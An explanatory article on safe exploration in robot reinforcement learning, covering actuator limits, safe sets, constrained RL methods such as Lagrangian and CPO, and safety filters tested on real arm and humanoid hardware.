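# Safe exploration in robot reinforcement learning: actuator limits and collision avoidance on real hardware

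## Exploration, actuator limits and collisions: the background

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns a task by trial and error. It tries an action, receives a number that scores the result, and adjusts its behaviour to raise its scores over time. Roboticists use it to teach machines to grasp objects, open doors and walk, often when nobody can specify the right motion in advance. Unlike errors in a video game, errors on a physical robot can break the robot or hurt someone.

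Safe exploration means trying to keep a robot within its limits both during and after learning. Some limits come from the robot's motors and joints, and others from its surroundings. Robohub's *Robot reinforcement learning* (2021), an article by four researchers in the field, states that a robot should not damage itself or its environment, and that the people working around it must be safe.

### Learning by trial and error

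*How to Train Your Robot with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ibarz, Tan and colleagues, 2020) introduces most of the terms that recur in all work on the subject. The *state* describes the robot and the part of the world that matters to the task, such as joint angles and speeds and the position of a block on a table. An *action* is a command, such as a target angle or a torque for each joint. The *reward* is the score that follows an action, and the *policy* is the rule, now usually a neural network, that maps the state to the next action. A real robot can seldom measure its state exactly, because its sensors are noisy and delayed, and it has to infer what they don't capture.

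An *episode* is one attempt at the task, from a starting position to success, failure or a time limit. A *reset* returns the robot and its surroundings to their starting positions. On hardware, this often requires a person to pick something up.

Learning is then a search for the policy with the highest expected total reward. Schoellig, Müller and colleagues (2026), in *A Decade of Learning-Based Control*, write this total as the sum of γᵏ · r(xₖ, uₖ) over the time steps k. Here x is the state, u the action, r the reward, and γ a discount factor below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The sum accounts for joint limits and obstacles only if the designer includes them in the reward.

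A program that always took the action currently estimated to be best would never find a better one, so it also has to *explore*, usually by adding random noise to the policy's output. If the robot chooses from a short list of commands, it picks one at random with some small probability. If the command is continuous, like a torque, the program draws it from a bell curve centred on the policy's output. In a demonstration by Schoellig and colleagues, a program learns to swing a pole upright on a moving cart using three commands (push left, push right, do nothing). Its performance fluctuates sharply during training, partly because of these random choices.

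The lurching does no harm on a simulated cart, but on a real robot the noise goes to the motors. Ibarz and colleagues warn that noise drawn afresh at every step makes the motion jerky and may damage the gearbox and the actuators. They recommend, among other things, noise that changes smoothly over time, or a filter that removes rapid changes from the commands. Both protect the gearbox, but neither prevents an arm from moving smoothly into a table.

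### Actuator limits and collisions

An actuator is a motor with its gearbox and electronics. An *actuator limit* restricts what the actuator may do, and each limit protects something different.

| Limit | What it bounds | What it protects |
|---|---|---|
| Position | The angle of the joint | The mechanical end stops, the cables that run through the joint, and neighbouring parts of the robot |
| Velocity | How fast the angle changes | Bearings and gears, and anything in the way, since impact energy grows with the square of speed |
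| Acceleration | How fast the velocity changes | The structure and the load, which both feel the inertial force |
| Jerk | How fast the acceleration changes | Gear teeth, from shock, and the whole arm, from vibration |
| Torque | The turning force | Gears, shafts and motor, and whatever the robot presses against |
| Temperature | Heat in the windings and electronics | The insulation of the windings, the magnets and the drive circuits |

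A joint can exceed its torque limit within milliseconds, but a motor heats up over seconds or minutes, so a long series of individually harmless commands can still overheat the motor.

*Safe Learning in Robotics* (Brunke, Greeff and colleagues, 2021) separates constraints on the input, such as actuation limits, from constraints on the state. A torque limit is much easier to enforce than a position limit. If a policy outputs 80 newton metres and the joint's limit is 60, software can send 60 instead. The position of a torque-controlled joint can't be clipped this way, because the angle a moment from now depends mostly on the speed the joint already has. Collision avoidance is also a constraint on the state. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025) gives its usual form as a minimum distance between robot and obstacle that must hold at every instant, including during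 learning.

### Three meanings of "safe"

Researchers mean different things when they claim that learning is safe. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) lists seven common formulations, of which three matter most for robots.

The loosest formulation of a safety constraint assigns a cost to each unsafe step and requires the expected total cost per episode to stay under a threshold. The constrained Markov decision process (CMDP), the standard formal model in the field, uses this formulation. A second formulation limits the probability that an episode contains any unsafe state, for example to 1%. The strictest requires the constraint to hold at every step with probability 1.

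Robots with the same average number of unsafe steps per episode can have very different chances of an unsafe episode. For example, one robot might brush the table for a single step in every episode, while another avoids contact for 99 episodes and grinds against the table for 100 steps in the next. Both average one unsafe step per episode, but the chance of an unsafe episode is 100% for the first robot and 1% for the second.

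Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026) point out in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* that the two formulations are not equivalent, although a suitable cost budget can imply a bound on the probability. By an inequality that Wachi and colleagues give, the probability of an unsafe episode is at most the expected number of unsafe steps in it. A budget of 0.01 unsafe steps therefore keeps the probability at or below 1%, while a budget of one step or more gives no useful bound.

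The appropriate meaning of safety depends on how much damage a violation would cause. For a mobile robot, *Implicit Safe Set Algorithm for Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) contrasts a limit on the number of crashes per run with the requirement that the robot never hit a pedestrian. *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (2025) reserves strict constraints for cases where a single violation is catastrophic, and finds looser ones adequate in simulation or where the robot can recover from a violation, such as slightly exceeding a speed limit. Strict constraints require an accurate model of the robot and tend to make it overcautious.

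Safety guarantees also differ in when they apply. According to *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022), the looser formulations let the learner explore every action and state regardless of safety. *Directional Constraints for Efficient Exploration in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds that machine-learning methods guarantee safety only in probability and only once learning has converged. Mestres and colleagues go further and bound, with high probability, the expected cost or collision probability of each successive policy during training. A robot could still satisfy this guarantee and collide in a given training episode. They also acknowledge that their practical implementation does not meet all the assumptions of the theory.

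### Braking distance and the safe set

A robot has to react before it reaches a limit. If a joint is turning towards its end stop at 1.0 rad/s (about 57 degrees a second) and its motor can slow it by at most 5 rad/s², it needs v²/(2a) = 1.0²/(2 × 5) = 0.1 rad to stop, a little under 6 degrees.

Now suppose the joint is 0.06 rad from the stop. Its position, speed and torque are all within bounds, but no policy can keep it from hitting the stop, because it needed to start braking at least 0.04 rad earlier. Even with full braking from this point, it hits the stop at √(1.0² − 2 × 5 × 0.06), or about 0.63 rad/s.

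Solved for speed, the formula gives a limit that falls as the joint nears the end stop. At a distance d from the stop, the joint may move at √(2ad) at most. *Viability-Preserving Passive Torque Control* (2025) applies this rule one control step ahead, checking the speed after the next step against the limit for the distance that will then remain. The look-ahead is necessary because a robot makes decisions at intervals and the joint keeps moving between them. At 50 decisions a second, a joint moving at 1.0 rad/s travels 0.02 rad before the next command can take effect.

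Real braking takes longer than the formula predicts. *Learning Robot Trajectories subject to Kinematic Joint Constraints* (2020) requires braking to stay within limits on acceleration and jerk, so the deceleration must build up gradually. If the joint needs 0.1 seconds to build up full deceleration and another 0.1 seconds to release it, the stopping distance grows from 0.1 to 0.15 rad. The constant 5 rad/s² is also an idealisation. According to *VRA* (2026), which models the voltage available to the motor, the deceleration a joint can achieve varies with its speed, so no constant bound can capture it. Near top speed, strong braking quickly uses up the available voltage.

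The *safe set* is the set of states from which the robot can still avoid every future violation. It is smaller than the set of states that violate no constraint now. The joint at 0.06 rad, for example, violates no constraint yet but can no longer avoid violating one. *VBOC* (La Rocca, Saveriano and Del Prete, 2023) uses the control theory term for the largest such set, the viability kernel. A state belongs to the kernel if some endless sequence of permitted commands keeps all later states within the constraints. A robot outside the kernel cannot return to it without violating a constraint on the way.

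The safe set is easy to draw for one joint, because the braking formula gives its boundary, but very hard to compute for a whole arm. The joints exert loads on one another, and the effect of gravity on the available braking depends on the arm's pose. The classical method uses a grid covering all combinations of joint position and speed. With 100 values for each joint's position and 100 for its speed, the grid has 10,000 points for one joint and 10²⁴ for six.

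La Rocca and colleagues reduce the work by computing only states on the boundary and training a neural network on those. They tested this on systems of up to three joints. They also prove that if an arm with limits on joint position, speed and torque is strong enough to hold itself up in every pose, slowing all its joints in proportion never takes it out of the safe set.

The same reasoning applies to collisions. *Viability-Preserving Passive Torque Control* identifies which states lead an arm to collide with itself by simulating braking to rest from many starting states. It labels a state safe only if the arm touches nothing on the way. Moving obstacles are harder to avoid because the robot does not control them. Robohub gives the example of prey that avoids each predator at every step while the predators together slowly trap it.

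### Why exploration is the hard part

All of this assumes that someone knows how the robot will respond to a command. Ibarz and colleagues point out that classical planning and control can solve the problem when engineers know this fully. Reinforcement learning is used when that knowledge is missing, and exploration favors actions with uncertain results because predictable ones provide little new information. Trying an action also provides the most direct evidence that it is dangerous.

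The robot cannot break this circle with data it does not yet have. Brunke and colleagues observe that safety guarantees can only come from the assumptions and structure engineers build into the problem. In practice that means a rough model with a bound on its error, a starting policy already known to be safe, or a region where no action can do harm. Vignola, Lee and colleagues still call safe exploration "a fundamental challenge" in *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026). They draw a finite set of possible models of the robot and require the constraints to hold under all of them. This is a sensible way to act on partial knowledge, though it can miss a danger that none of the sampled models contains.

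It is unclear whether such caution slows learning. Ibarz and colleagues found that overly tight constraints limit exploration and can make learning slow. But Schoellig and colleagues added a safety filter to their simulated cart and pole, and the program then kept the cart within bounds and needed fewer trials to learn the task. The filter sits between the policy and the motors and changes any action that would lead out of the safe set. Because this was one toy problem in simulation, it shows only that safety and fast learning can be compatible.

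Small risks also add up over a training run. A robot that makes 50 decisions a second makes 180,000 in an hour. If each decision has a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing a violation, the expected number of violations in that hour is 1.8, and the chance of having none is (1 − 0.00001)^180,000, or about 17%. Ibarz and colleagues mention a four-legged robot that learned to walk from two hours of data, which is quick for this kind of learning. At the same risk per decision, the chance of two hours without a violation is about 3%.

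A 99% chance of an hour without a violation would require a risk of about 1 in 18 million per decision. At that rate, a robot would average one violation in about 100 hours, so an ordinary training session is too short to confirm the figure.

The 17% assumes that violations are independent. They usually cluster, because a joint that is past its limit at one decision tends to be past it at the next, so the same 1.8 violations an hour fall into fewer but longer incidents. The time span a probability covers matters as much as the probability itself. Brunke and colleagues define an intermediate level of safety at which a constraint holds with some probability at each time step, and the robot in this example meets it at 99.999% despite these violations.

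### What a simulator gives

A simulator removes most of these difficulties. It resets episodes automatically and provides the exact state of the robot and every object, whereas a real robot has only its sensors. It also computes when and where bodies touch, and a simulated fall damages no hardware. Ibarz and colleagues note that simulated training can run orders of magnitude faster than real time, while a physical robot needs a person to reset experiments, watch the hardware and keep things safe.

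Many teams therefore train a policy entirely in simulation, where failures during exploration are harmless, and then run it on the robot without further training, which roboticists call *zero-shot transfer*. But the policy has learned the simulated robot's limits, and the real robot responds somewhat differently to the same command, a difference known as the *sim-to-real gap*. In the braking example, suppose the simulated joint slows at 5 rad/s² and the real one at only 4 rad/s². A policy that has learned to start braking 0.1 rad before the end stop hits the stop at about 0.45 rad/s.

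## Simulated navigation in Safety Gym: how a constraint differs from a penalty in the reward

A crash in a simulator damages nothing, so simulators are a natural place to compare methods for safe exploration. OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019) gave researchers a common set of simulated environments for this. *Trustworthy Reinforcement Learning Against Intrinsic Vulnerabilities* (2022), a survey, counted it among the most popular public benchmarks in the field. Newer suites include *Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) and *CRAX* (2026), but the 2019 results still show clearly what changes when a designer sets a limit on unsafe behaviour instead of a penalty for it.

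### Robots, hazards and the cost budget

In each environment a robot has to cross a cluttered floor to reach a goal, press a button or push a box. The simplest robot, Point, moves in a plane and has one actuator for turning and one for driving forwards or backwards. Car steers by running its two driven wheels at different speeds. Doggo has four legs with three controls each, so it has to learn to walk before it can do any of the tasks.

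The robot has to avoid several kinds of things. Hazards are circles on the ground that it can drive across. Pillars stay fixed, vases move when the robot bumps them, and "gremlins" move by themselves. In the button task, pressing the wrong button also counts as unsafe. The simulator rearranges the layout at the start of every episode, which stops the *agent* (the program that learns and acts) from memorising one safe path.

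At every step the simulator returns a reward for progress on the task and a separate cost, which is 1 if the robot is doing something unsafe and 0 otherwise. *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ray, Achiam and Amodei), the paper that accompanied Safety Gym's release, used episodes of 1,000 steps and allowed an expected total cost of 25 per episode.

That budget is generous, since an agent that meets it exactly is unsafe for 2.5% of its steps and may drive through a hazard in every episode. Ray and colleagues trained the Point and Car agents for 10 million steps, so an agent that kept to its budget throughout could still accumulate 250,000 unsafe steps. The cost also doesn't depend on severity, so a robot that grazes a pillar for one step incurs the same cost as one that hits it at full speed. This is fine for comparing algorithms, but 25 steps of contact per episode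 between an industrial arm and a person would be unacceptable.

### Setting a penalty and setting a limit

Instead of tracking a separate cost, a designer can subtract a penalty from the reward whenever something goes wrong. Suppose a delivery robot can choose between two routes. The fast one earns 10 but ends in a crash 1% of the time, and the safe one earns 8 and never does. With a penalty of P per crash, the fast route is worth 10 − 0.01P on average, which is more than the safe route whenever P is below 200. A designer who considered a crash ten times as bad as a fast delivery is good would set P to 100, and the robot would learn to take the fast route.

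A penalty of 200 creates a different problem by teaching the agent to stand still. Early in training, an agent that crashes in 30% of its episodes has an expected return of at most 10 − 0.3 × 200 = −50, while standing still earns 0. Moving can earn more than standing still only once the crash rate is below 5%, and the agent cannot reach that rate without practice.

The threshold of 200 is also specific to these rewards. If the designer doubles the reward for both routes, perhaps to encourage delivery, the threshold becomes 400. A limit of one crash in 200 episodes allows the same crash rate whatever the rewards are.

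Ray and colleagues argue that nobody can work out the right penalty from a desired level of safety before running the learning algorithm. They add that a fixed penalty does not keep the agent safe during training, even if the final policy is safe. In the release post, OpenAI compares the penalty to a fine that a self-driving car pays for each collision. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the designer picks the fine and finds out after training how often the car crashes. A constraint lets the designer pick the acceptable crash rate instead, and the algorithm adjusts the fine.

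### The Lagrangian method

Written out, the constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) is an optimisation problem. Among all policies π, find the one that

maximises J_r(π) = E[Σ γᵗ · r(sₜ, aₜ)]

subject to J_c(π) = E[Σ γᵗ · c(sₜ, aₜ)] ≤ d.

Here s is the state, a the action, c the cost, d the budget, and E an average over episodes, with r and γ as before. Ray and colleagues left out the discounting, so J_c in their experiments is the expected number of unsafe steps per episode. They set d to 25.

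When taking more risk earns more reward, an agent that solves a CMDP perfectly takes as much risk as the limit allows. In the delivery example, suppose the limit is one crash in 200 episodes, or 0.5%. The robot does best by taking the fast route half the time, which earns 9 on average and causes crashes at exactly the permitted rate.

A Lagrangian method finds such a policy by turning the constraint back into a penalty, but one whose size changes during training. It works with the function

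L(θ, λ) = J_r(θ) − λ · (J_c(θ) − d),

where θ stands for the weights of the policy network and λ, the multiplier, is the current price of one unit of cost. Each round of training has three steps:

1. Run the current policy for a batch of episodes and average the rewards and costs.
2. Adjust θ to increase J_r − λ · J_c, as in ordinary reinforcement learning with a penalty of λ.
3. Adjust the multiplier: λ becomes λ + η · (J_c − d), or 0 if that is negative, where η is a small step size.

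In the delivery example, the multiplier λ should settle around 200, the penalty at which the two routes are equally good for the agent, so the designer no longer has to guess this value. λ may overshoot first. The agent favours the fast route when λ is below 200, which pushes λ up, and the safe route when λ is above 200, which pushes it back down, so the crash rate can swing too.

The third step is a problem for robots because the multiplier λ rises only when the measured cost exceeds the budget, after the violations have already happened. Ray and colleagues used batches of 30,000 steps, or 30 episodes, for Point and Car. If an untrained policy averages 60 unsafe steps per episode, the robot takes 30 × 60 = 1,800 unsafe steps before λ first changes. With η = 0.01, λ then rises from 0 to 0.35, which may be far too little to change the agent's behaviour in the next batch.

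Even with a budget of zero, the delay remains because λ rises only after the first contact. Starting with a very large λ makes the untrained agent stand still again. If the budget is above zero, λ then falls until the agent starts moving and violating the constraint again, but with a budget of zero, λ never falls and the agent may never move.

In simulation, 1,800 steps inside a coloured circle use some computing time, but the first batch could wreck the gearbox of a real arm. Ray and colleagues acknowledge that algorithms that use neither a model of their surroundings nor stored past experience "must continually experience unsafe events in order to learn about them".

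### Constrained Policy Optimization

*Constrained Policy Optimization* (Achiam, Held and colleagues, 2017) had already introduced an algorithm, CPO, that tries to avoid this delay by keeping every successive policy close to the budget, instead of reacting once a policy has exceeded it.

To learn the cost of a new policy, one would normally have to run it. CPO predicts the cost from episodes that the current policy πₖ has already produced, and accepts a new policy only if

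J_c(πₖ) + E[A_c(s, a)] / (1 − γ) ≤ d.

The *cost advantage* A_c(s, a) is how much more cost is likely to follow from taking action a in state s than from following the current policy. The average covers the states the current policy visits and the actions the new policy would take in them. If the current policy has a cost of 20 and the new actions would add 3, the predicted cost is 23, which is within a budget of 25.

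This prediction doesn't account for the different places a new policy will visit. A robot that turns slightly earlier may reach a patch of hazards that the old policy never came near. Because the prediction is good only for small changes, CPO requires the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the old and new policies, a standard measure of how differently they distribute their actions, to stay below a small number δ. The policies that satisfy this limit form the *trust region*, and CPO looks there for the policy with the highest predicted reward that also meets the cost condition.

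Achiam and colleagues prove that the cost of the next policy is then at most

d + √(2δ) · γ · ε / (1 − γ)²,

where ε is the size of the largest average cost advantage of the new policy in any state. For typical settings of δ = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, the second term is about 1,400ε. But if each step costs at most 1, the discounted cost of an episode cannot exceed 1/(1 − γ) = 100, however badly the agent behaves. Once ε is above about 0.07, the bound allows more cost than the worst possible policy could incur. Achiam and colleagues had also derived a stricter update that would keep every policy fully within budget, given a starting policy that is. They replaced it because its steps would be too small when the discount factor is close to 1.

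Even this loose bound requires exact values of J_c and A_c. In practice, CPO estimates J_c from a limited batch of episodes and A_c with a second neural network trained to predict costs. If the estimate of the added cost is 5 too low, a policy with a predicted cost of 23 has an actual cost of 28. Such underestimates are to be expected, because CPO looks for the highest reward among policies that appear to fit the budget, and a risky policy can appear to fit when its cost is underestimated.

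### What the comparison found

Ray and colleagues compared CPO with two standard algorithms, PPO (Proximal Policy Optimization) and TRPO (Trust Region Policy Optimization), and with Lagrangian versions of both. The plain versions received no information about costs. The table gives averages over the 18 environments with constraints, as fractions of the plain PPO result.

| Algorithm | Reward | Cost above the budget | Cost per step over all of training |
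|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| TRPO | 1.09 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.24 | 0.03 | 0.25 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.33 | 0.02 | 0.27 |
| CPO | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.65 |

The Lagrangian agents eliminated nearly all of the excess cost but lost two thirds to three quarters of the reward. CPO kept most of the reward, but also more than half of the excess cost. This reversed the earlier finding of Achiam and colleagues, and it is more credible because Joshua Achiam, first author of the CPO paper, is also joint first author of this one. However, Ray and colleagues used only three random seeds per environment, tuned the settings by hand, and left out a learned failure predictor that the original CPO experiments had included.

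The Safety Gym paper attributes CPO's violations to approximation errors. The Lagrangian agents also relied on approximations but must be more tolerant of error, plausibly because λ keeps rising while the measured cost is above the budget, until it outweighs a consistent error. CPO calculates its penalty afresh at each update, so it can repeat the same mistake indefinitely.

The averages hide the worst results, which came from Doggo, the simulated robot most like a real one. Plain PPO learned to walk and collect reward on Doggo. PPO-Lagrangian kept its costs down but earned 0.00 of the PPO reward, and TRPO-Lagrangian earned 0.05. CPO earned 0.55 but exceeded the cost limit by slightly more than plain PPO did. None of the constrained algorithms found a policy that both walked well and stayed within the limit.

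The last column of the table is the most relevant to safe exploration because it counts unsafe steps throughout training as well as those of the finished policy. Ray and colleagues recommend it for that reason, but concede that it cannot distinguish a steady low rate of unsafe steps from occasional large swings. Even the lowest figure in the column is a quarter of the figure for an agent with no knowledge of the hazards.

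### Limiting each change to the policy

Later algorithms returned to CPO's aim of controlling every update. *Projection-Based Constrained Policy Optimization* first makes an ordinary update that ignores the constraint, then replaces the resulting policy with a nearby one that satisfies it. In *SafeMPO*, Mattick, Seuß and Mutschler (2026) make the policy somewhat safer at each update rather than trying to satisfy the constraint in one step. They report more stable training at the start, before the agent has learned where the limits lie. They also prove that the policies converge to the safe region, though violations can still occur before convergence.

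The bound that Mestres and colleagues prove for policies during training belongs to a method called robust safe gradient flow-based reinforcement learning (RSGF-RL), which works on the weights of the policy network. Let V be the expected cost of the current policy minus its budget, so that a negative V means the policy is within budget. Let ∇V be the gradient, which describes how V responds to small changes in the weights, and let p be the change that ordinary reinforcement learning would make. RSGF-RL picks the change ξ closest to p that satisfies

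α · V + ∇V · ξ + (β/2) · ‖ξ‖² ≤ 0,

and moves the weights by h · ξ, where h is a step size and α and β are positive constants. The last term on the left makes long steps harder to justify, because a gradient is accurate only nearby.

An example is a policy with a single weight, where α = 0.1, β = 1, ∇V = 2 and the proposed change, p = 3, would increase the cost. If the policy is 10 units under budget (V = −10), the rule reduces the change to about 0.45. If the policy is at its budget, the change is 0. If it is 10 units over, the change becomes −0.59, which lowers the cost but may also lower the reward. The permitted increase in cost shrinks as the policy approaches its budget, much as a joint's permitted speed shrinks near its end stop.

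In practice, Mestres and colleagues run a normal PPO update and keep it if it satisfies the rule. Otherwise they use the nearest update that does. This resembles a safety filter, but it checks changes to the policy rather than individual actions, so exploration noise still reaches the simulated motors unchecked.

### The bound on violations during training

If V and its gradient were known exactly, the step size were small enough and the first policy were within budget, every later policy would be too. With estimates, Mestres and colleagues prove a weaker result. With high probability, V stays below the following margin throughout a given number of updates:

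ζ + ε + (√n · ζ′ + ε)² / (2α(β − L · h)).

Here n is the number of weights, L measures how quickly the gradient can change, and h is the largest step size. The sampling error ε comes from running a limited number of episodes, or *rollouts*, before each update. The number required grows with 1/ε², so halving the error takes four times as many. The biases ζ (in the estimated cost) and ζ′ (in each component of its gradient) come from shortcuts in practical algorithms, such as using a neural network to predict costs, and more rollouts don't reduce them. A designer who knew the margin could tighten the budget by the same amount and so satisfy the original constraint with high probability, but Mestres and colleagues have no tight estimate of the biases in their own experiments.

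The bound also requires far more rollouts than is practical. Their policy network for squatting has more than 163,000 weights, and training took about 6,000 updates. Suppose each component of the gradient estimate is at most 1 in size, and an error of ε = 1 is acceptable. For the bound to hold with 99% probability over the whole run, their formula then requires about 8.7 million rollouts per update. They used 4,096 simulated robots, each running for about half a second between updates.

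The implementation does not meet some of the assumptions, including this condition and the one on step size. In the crawling task, Mestres and colleagues also tightened the height limit from 0.3 to 0.2 metres during training, which the analysis does not directly cover. They describe the guarantees as loose compared with the safety they observed.

The guarantee is loose at the paper's settings. An untrained humanoid falls over, so its first policy normally exceeds the budget, and the theory guarantees only that this initial excess shrinks by a factor of 1 − αh per update. For the humanoid, α is 0.00002 and h is 0.5, so the guaranteed reduction over 6,000 updates is about 6%.

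The constraint is meant to keep the chance that a humanoid episode contains a violation at or below 10%. Mestres and colleagues encode this target as a cost at each step, and their proof gives an upper bound of exactly 10% when there is no discounting. With their discount factor of 0.99 and 500 steps per episode, the same proof gives a bound of about 300%, which places no limit on the probability. Only the experiments, therefore, show that the trained policies behave well.

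### A humanoid and a drone

Mestres and colleagues trained a Unitree G1 humanoid to walk, squat and crawl, and a small Crazyflie drone to fly between targets while some obstacles moved at random and others came straight towards it. The walking policy had to keep the robot's base at least 0.67 metres above the ground, limit its roll and pitch, and keep the centre of pressure within the area spanned by its feet. RSGF-RL produced far fewer violations than plain PPO and eventually reached a similar reward. On squatting, it was safer than CPO with a higher reward, and safer than PPO-Lagrangian with nearly the same reward.

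They also tested PPO with a plain penalty in the reward. On squatting, a well-chosen penalty matched RSGF-RL in both safety and reward, but they found that the right weight depends heavily on the task and saw no way to choose it in advance. For the drone, larger penalties made PPO training unstable, though they say more careful tuning might have helped.

All of this learning took place in simulators. The squatting policy needed about 590 million steps, which would take a single robot 137 days of continuous running at 50 decisions a second. The real humanoid and drone ran the finished policies without further training. The comparisons of violation rates also come from simulated episodes. Mestres and colleagues report that the real drone avoided obstacles, including two approaching ones, and stayed inside its arena. The method limited violations by simulated robots, but the safety of the real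 ones depended on how well the policies transferred. To improve transfer, the researchers varied friction, sensor errors and outside disturbances during the humanoid's training, and drag, thrust and command delays during the drone's.

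## The Unitree H1 humanoid: the same limits in simulation and on hardware

Violation rates measured in simulation don't establish how often a real robot exceeds its limits. In *Safe Execution of RL Policies via Acceleration-based CBF-QP Constraint Enforcement*, Muraccioli, Cariou and colleagues (2026) counted violations both in simulation and on hardware. They put the same safety filter between the policy and the motors on two robots, a Kinova Gen3 arm with seven joints and a Unitree H1 humanoid with 19.

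Both policies had finished training before these experiments, so neither robot was learning during them. Keeping a finished policy within its limits is easier than safe exploration, but a filter that can't do that is unlikely to work while a policy is still learning.

The arm ran a publicly available reaching policy trained without safety constraints. The humanoid ran a walking policy that controls only the legs. That policy's training in simulation included limits on joint position and torque and a rule against ankle collisions.

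### Constraints as Terminations

The walking policy learned these limits through a method called Constraints as Terminations, which Chane-Sane, Leziart and colleagues (2024), in *CaT*, developed for four-legged robots. When the simulated robot violates a constraint, it risks losing the reward for that step and all later ones. The simulation itself carries on, and the learning algorithm simply multiplies the rewards by 1 − δ, where δ is the probability of losing them. For a single constraint,

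δ = p_max · min(c / c_max, 1).

Here c is the size of the violation, c_max is a running average of the worst recent violations, and p_max is the highest probability the designer allows. If the robot violates several constraints at once, the method uses the largest δ.

Suppose a joint with a limit of 3 newton metres applies 4, the worst recent violation (c_max) was 2 newton metres over the limit, and p_max is 0.25. Then δ is 0.25 × 1/2 = 0.125. If the robot receives a reward of 1 per step and the discount factor is 0.99, its discounted future rewards add up to about 100, and the violation reduces that total by about 12.5. As the policy improves, c_max shrinks, so the same excess produces a larger δ and a larger loss of reward.

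Doubling all the rewards would also double this loss, so the designer doesn't have to readjust it, as they would a fixed penalty. But the method requires rewards that are never negative, because if the robot's expected future rewards were negative, losing them would raise its total.

Chane-Sane and colleagues set p_max to 1 for collisions of the knees or body and for hard foot impacts. For the other constraints, including torque, they raised it from 0.05 to 0.25 during training. When they set p_max to 1 for every constraint, the robot earned no reward. They had more than 60 constraint terms, and an untrained robot always violates some of them, so it never received a useful signal.

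The gradual version learned to walk in simulation and exceeded the torque limit in at least one joint 0.5% of the time, compared with 8% for another constrained method. On a real Solo-12, a light four-legged robot, the average over an obstacle course was also 0.5%. Expressing the walking task itself as a constraint made the robot better at crossing obstacles but raised the average to 1.7%. These rates are low, but nothing in the trained policy prevents an individual violation.

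### How the filter works

The walking policy outputs a target angle for each joint, and a simple controller converts it into a torque:

τ_RL = K_p · (q_RL − q) − K_d · v.

Here q is the joint's angle, v its speed and q_RL the target, while K_p and K_d set how stiff and how damped the joint is. The filter looks for the torque closest to τ_RL that respects every limit. To do this it needs a model of how torque produces motion,

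τ = M · a + C · v + g − τ_ext,

where a is the acceleration of the joints, M their inertia, C · v the forces the moving joints exert on one another, g the effect of gravity, and τ_ext the effect of outside forces such as the ground pushing on the feet.

Muraccioli and colleagues let the filter choose a, because every limit then becomes a linear inequality in a. Finding the closest permitted point under linear inequalities is a *quadratic program*, which a computer can solve quickly. On the H1, a full cycle took about 0.35 milliseconds.

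The torque limit needs no further work:

τ_min ≤ M · a + C · v + g − τ_ext ≤ τ_max.

The speed limit uses a *control barrier function* (CBF), a function h that is non-negative on a chosen set of safe states, with a rule limiting how fast it may fall. For a joint with a top speed of v_max, h = v_max − v. The rule is that h may fall no faster than λ · h, where λ is a positive constant. Because h falls at the rate a, this means

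a ≤ λ · (v_max − v).

With λ = 10 and a top speed of 2 rad/s, a joint moving at 1.8 rad/s may accelerate at no more than 2 rad/s². At 2 rad/s it may not accelerate at all, and above that it has to slow down.

For a position limit, h = q_max − q, and its rate of change is −v. The filter can't choose v, because the joint already has that speed, so Muraccioli and colleagues place a condition on the second derivative of h as well:

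a ≤ −λ · v + λ² / (4ζ²) · (q_max − q).

The constant ζ is at least 1, and larger values make the joint brake earlier. With λ = 10 and ζ = 1, a joint 0.2 rad from its limit and moving towards it at 1 rad/s must satisfy a ≤ −10 + 25 × 0.2 = −5, so it must decelerate at 5 rad/s² or more.

A deceleration of 2.5 rad/s² would be enough to stop the joint in time, according to the braking formula. The filter brakes harder at first and then eases off. If the joint follows the condition exactly, its distance from the limit is 0.2 · e^(−5t), which falls to 0.074 rad after 0.2 seconds and never reaches zero.

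With these constants, this works only if the joint's initial speed in rad/s is at most five times its initial distance from the limit in radians. The joint in the example just meets this condition. If it started at 1.5 rad/s, it could satisfy the inequality at every moment and still cross the limit after 0.4 seconds, though by only about 0.005 rad.

The motor also has to be strong enough to meet the position condition. If it can slow the joint by at most 4 rad/s², no torque within the limit meets that condition, and the program has no solution.

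To prevent self-collision, the filter calculates the distance e between two parts of the robot and sets h = e − d_s, where d_s is a safety margin. It then applies the same second-order condition, which usually involves several joints at once. To keep the two arms from colliding, for example, it may slow either arm or both.

The researchers tried two definitions of "closest". The torque version keeps the torques as near as possible to those the policy commanded, while the acceleration version does the same for joint accelerations. The two give identical results when no limit is active.

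### Results on the arm and the humanoid

The filter barely changed the Kinova's ordinary reaching movements. When the arm moved between two targets 200 mm apart, any added deviation from the policy's usual path was below 0.5 mm, according to statistical tests.

The researchers then replaced the reference pose from training with the manufacturer's default pose, a situation the policy hadn't learned to handle. Without the filter, the fourth joint went past its limit and triggered the arm's built-in safety shutdown. Both versions of the filter kept the joint within its limit.

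On the H1, Muraccioli and colleagues added speed limits and further self-collision checks to the limits used in training. They ran the policy with a commanded speed of zero, but the robot kept stepping and drifted. The table gives violations per second, counted across all joints.

| Limit | Real robot, no filter | Real robot, torque version | Real robot, acceleration version | Simulation, no filter | Simulation, either version |
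|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position | 0.02 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Velocity | 1.05 | 0.80 | 1.32 | 0 | 0 |
| Self-collision | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Torque | 8.97 | 0 | 0 | 3.14 | 0 |
| Total | 10.04 | 0.80 | 1.32 | 3.14 | 0 |

The same policy broke its limits about three times as often on the real robot as in simulation. Most of these violations were of the torque limit, which the policy was trained to respect. The filter eliminated every violation in simulation, and its torque version eliminated 92% of those on hardware.

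The 92% figure is less impressive than it looks because 8.97 of the 9.24 violations per second that the filter removed were torque violations, which software can prevent by clipping the command. Muraccioli and colleagues didn't test clipping alone on the real H1. The filter's advantage over clipping has to come from the other kinds of violation, but the unfiltered robot almost never exceeded a position limit and never hit itself.

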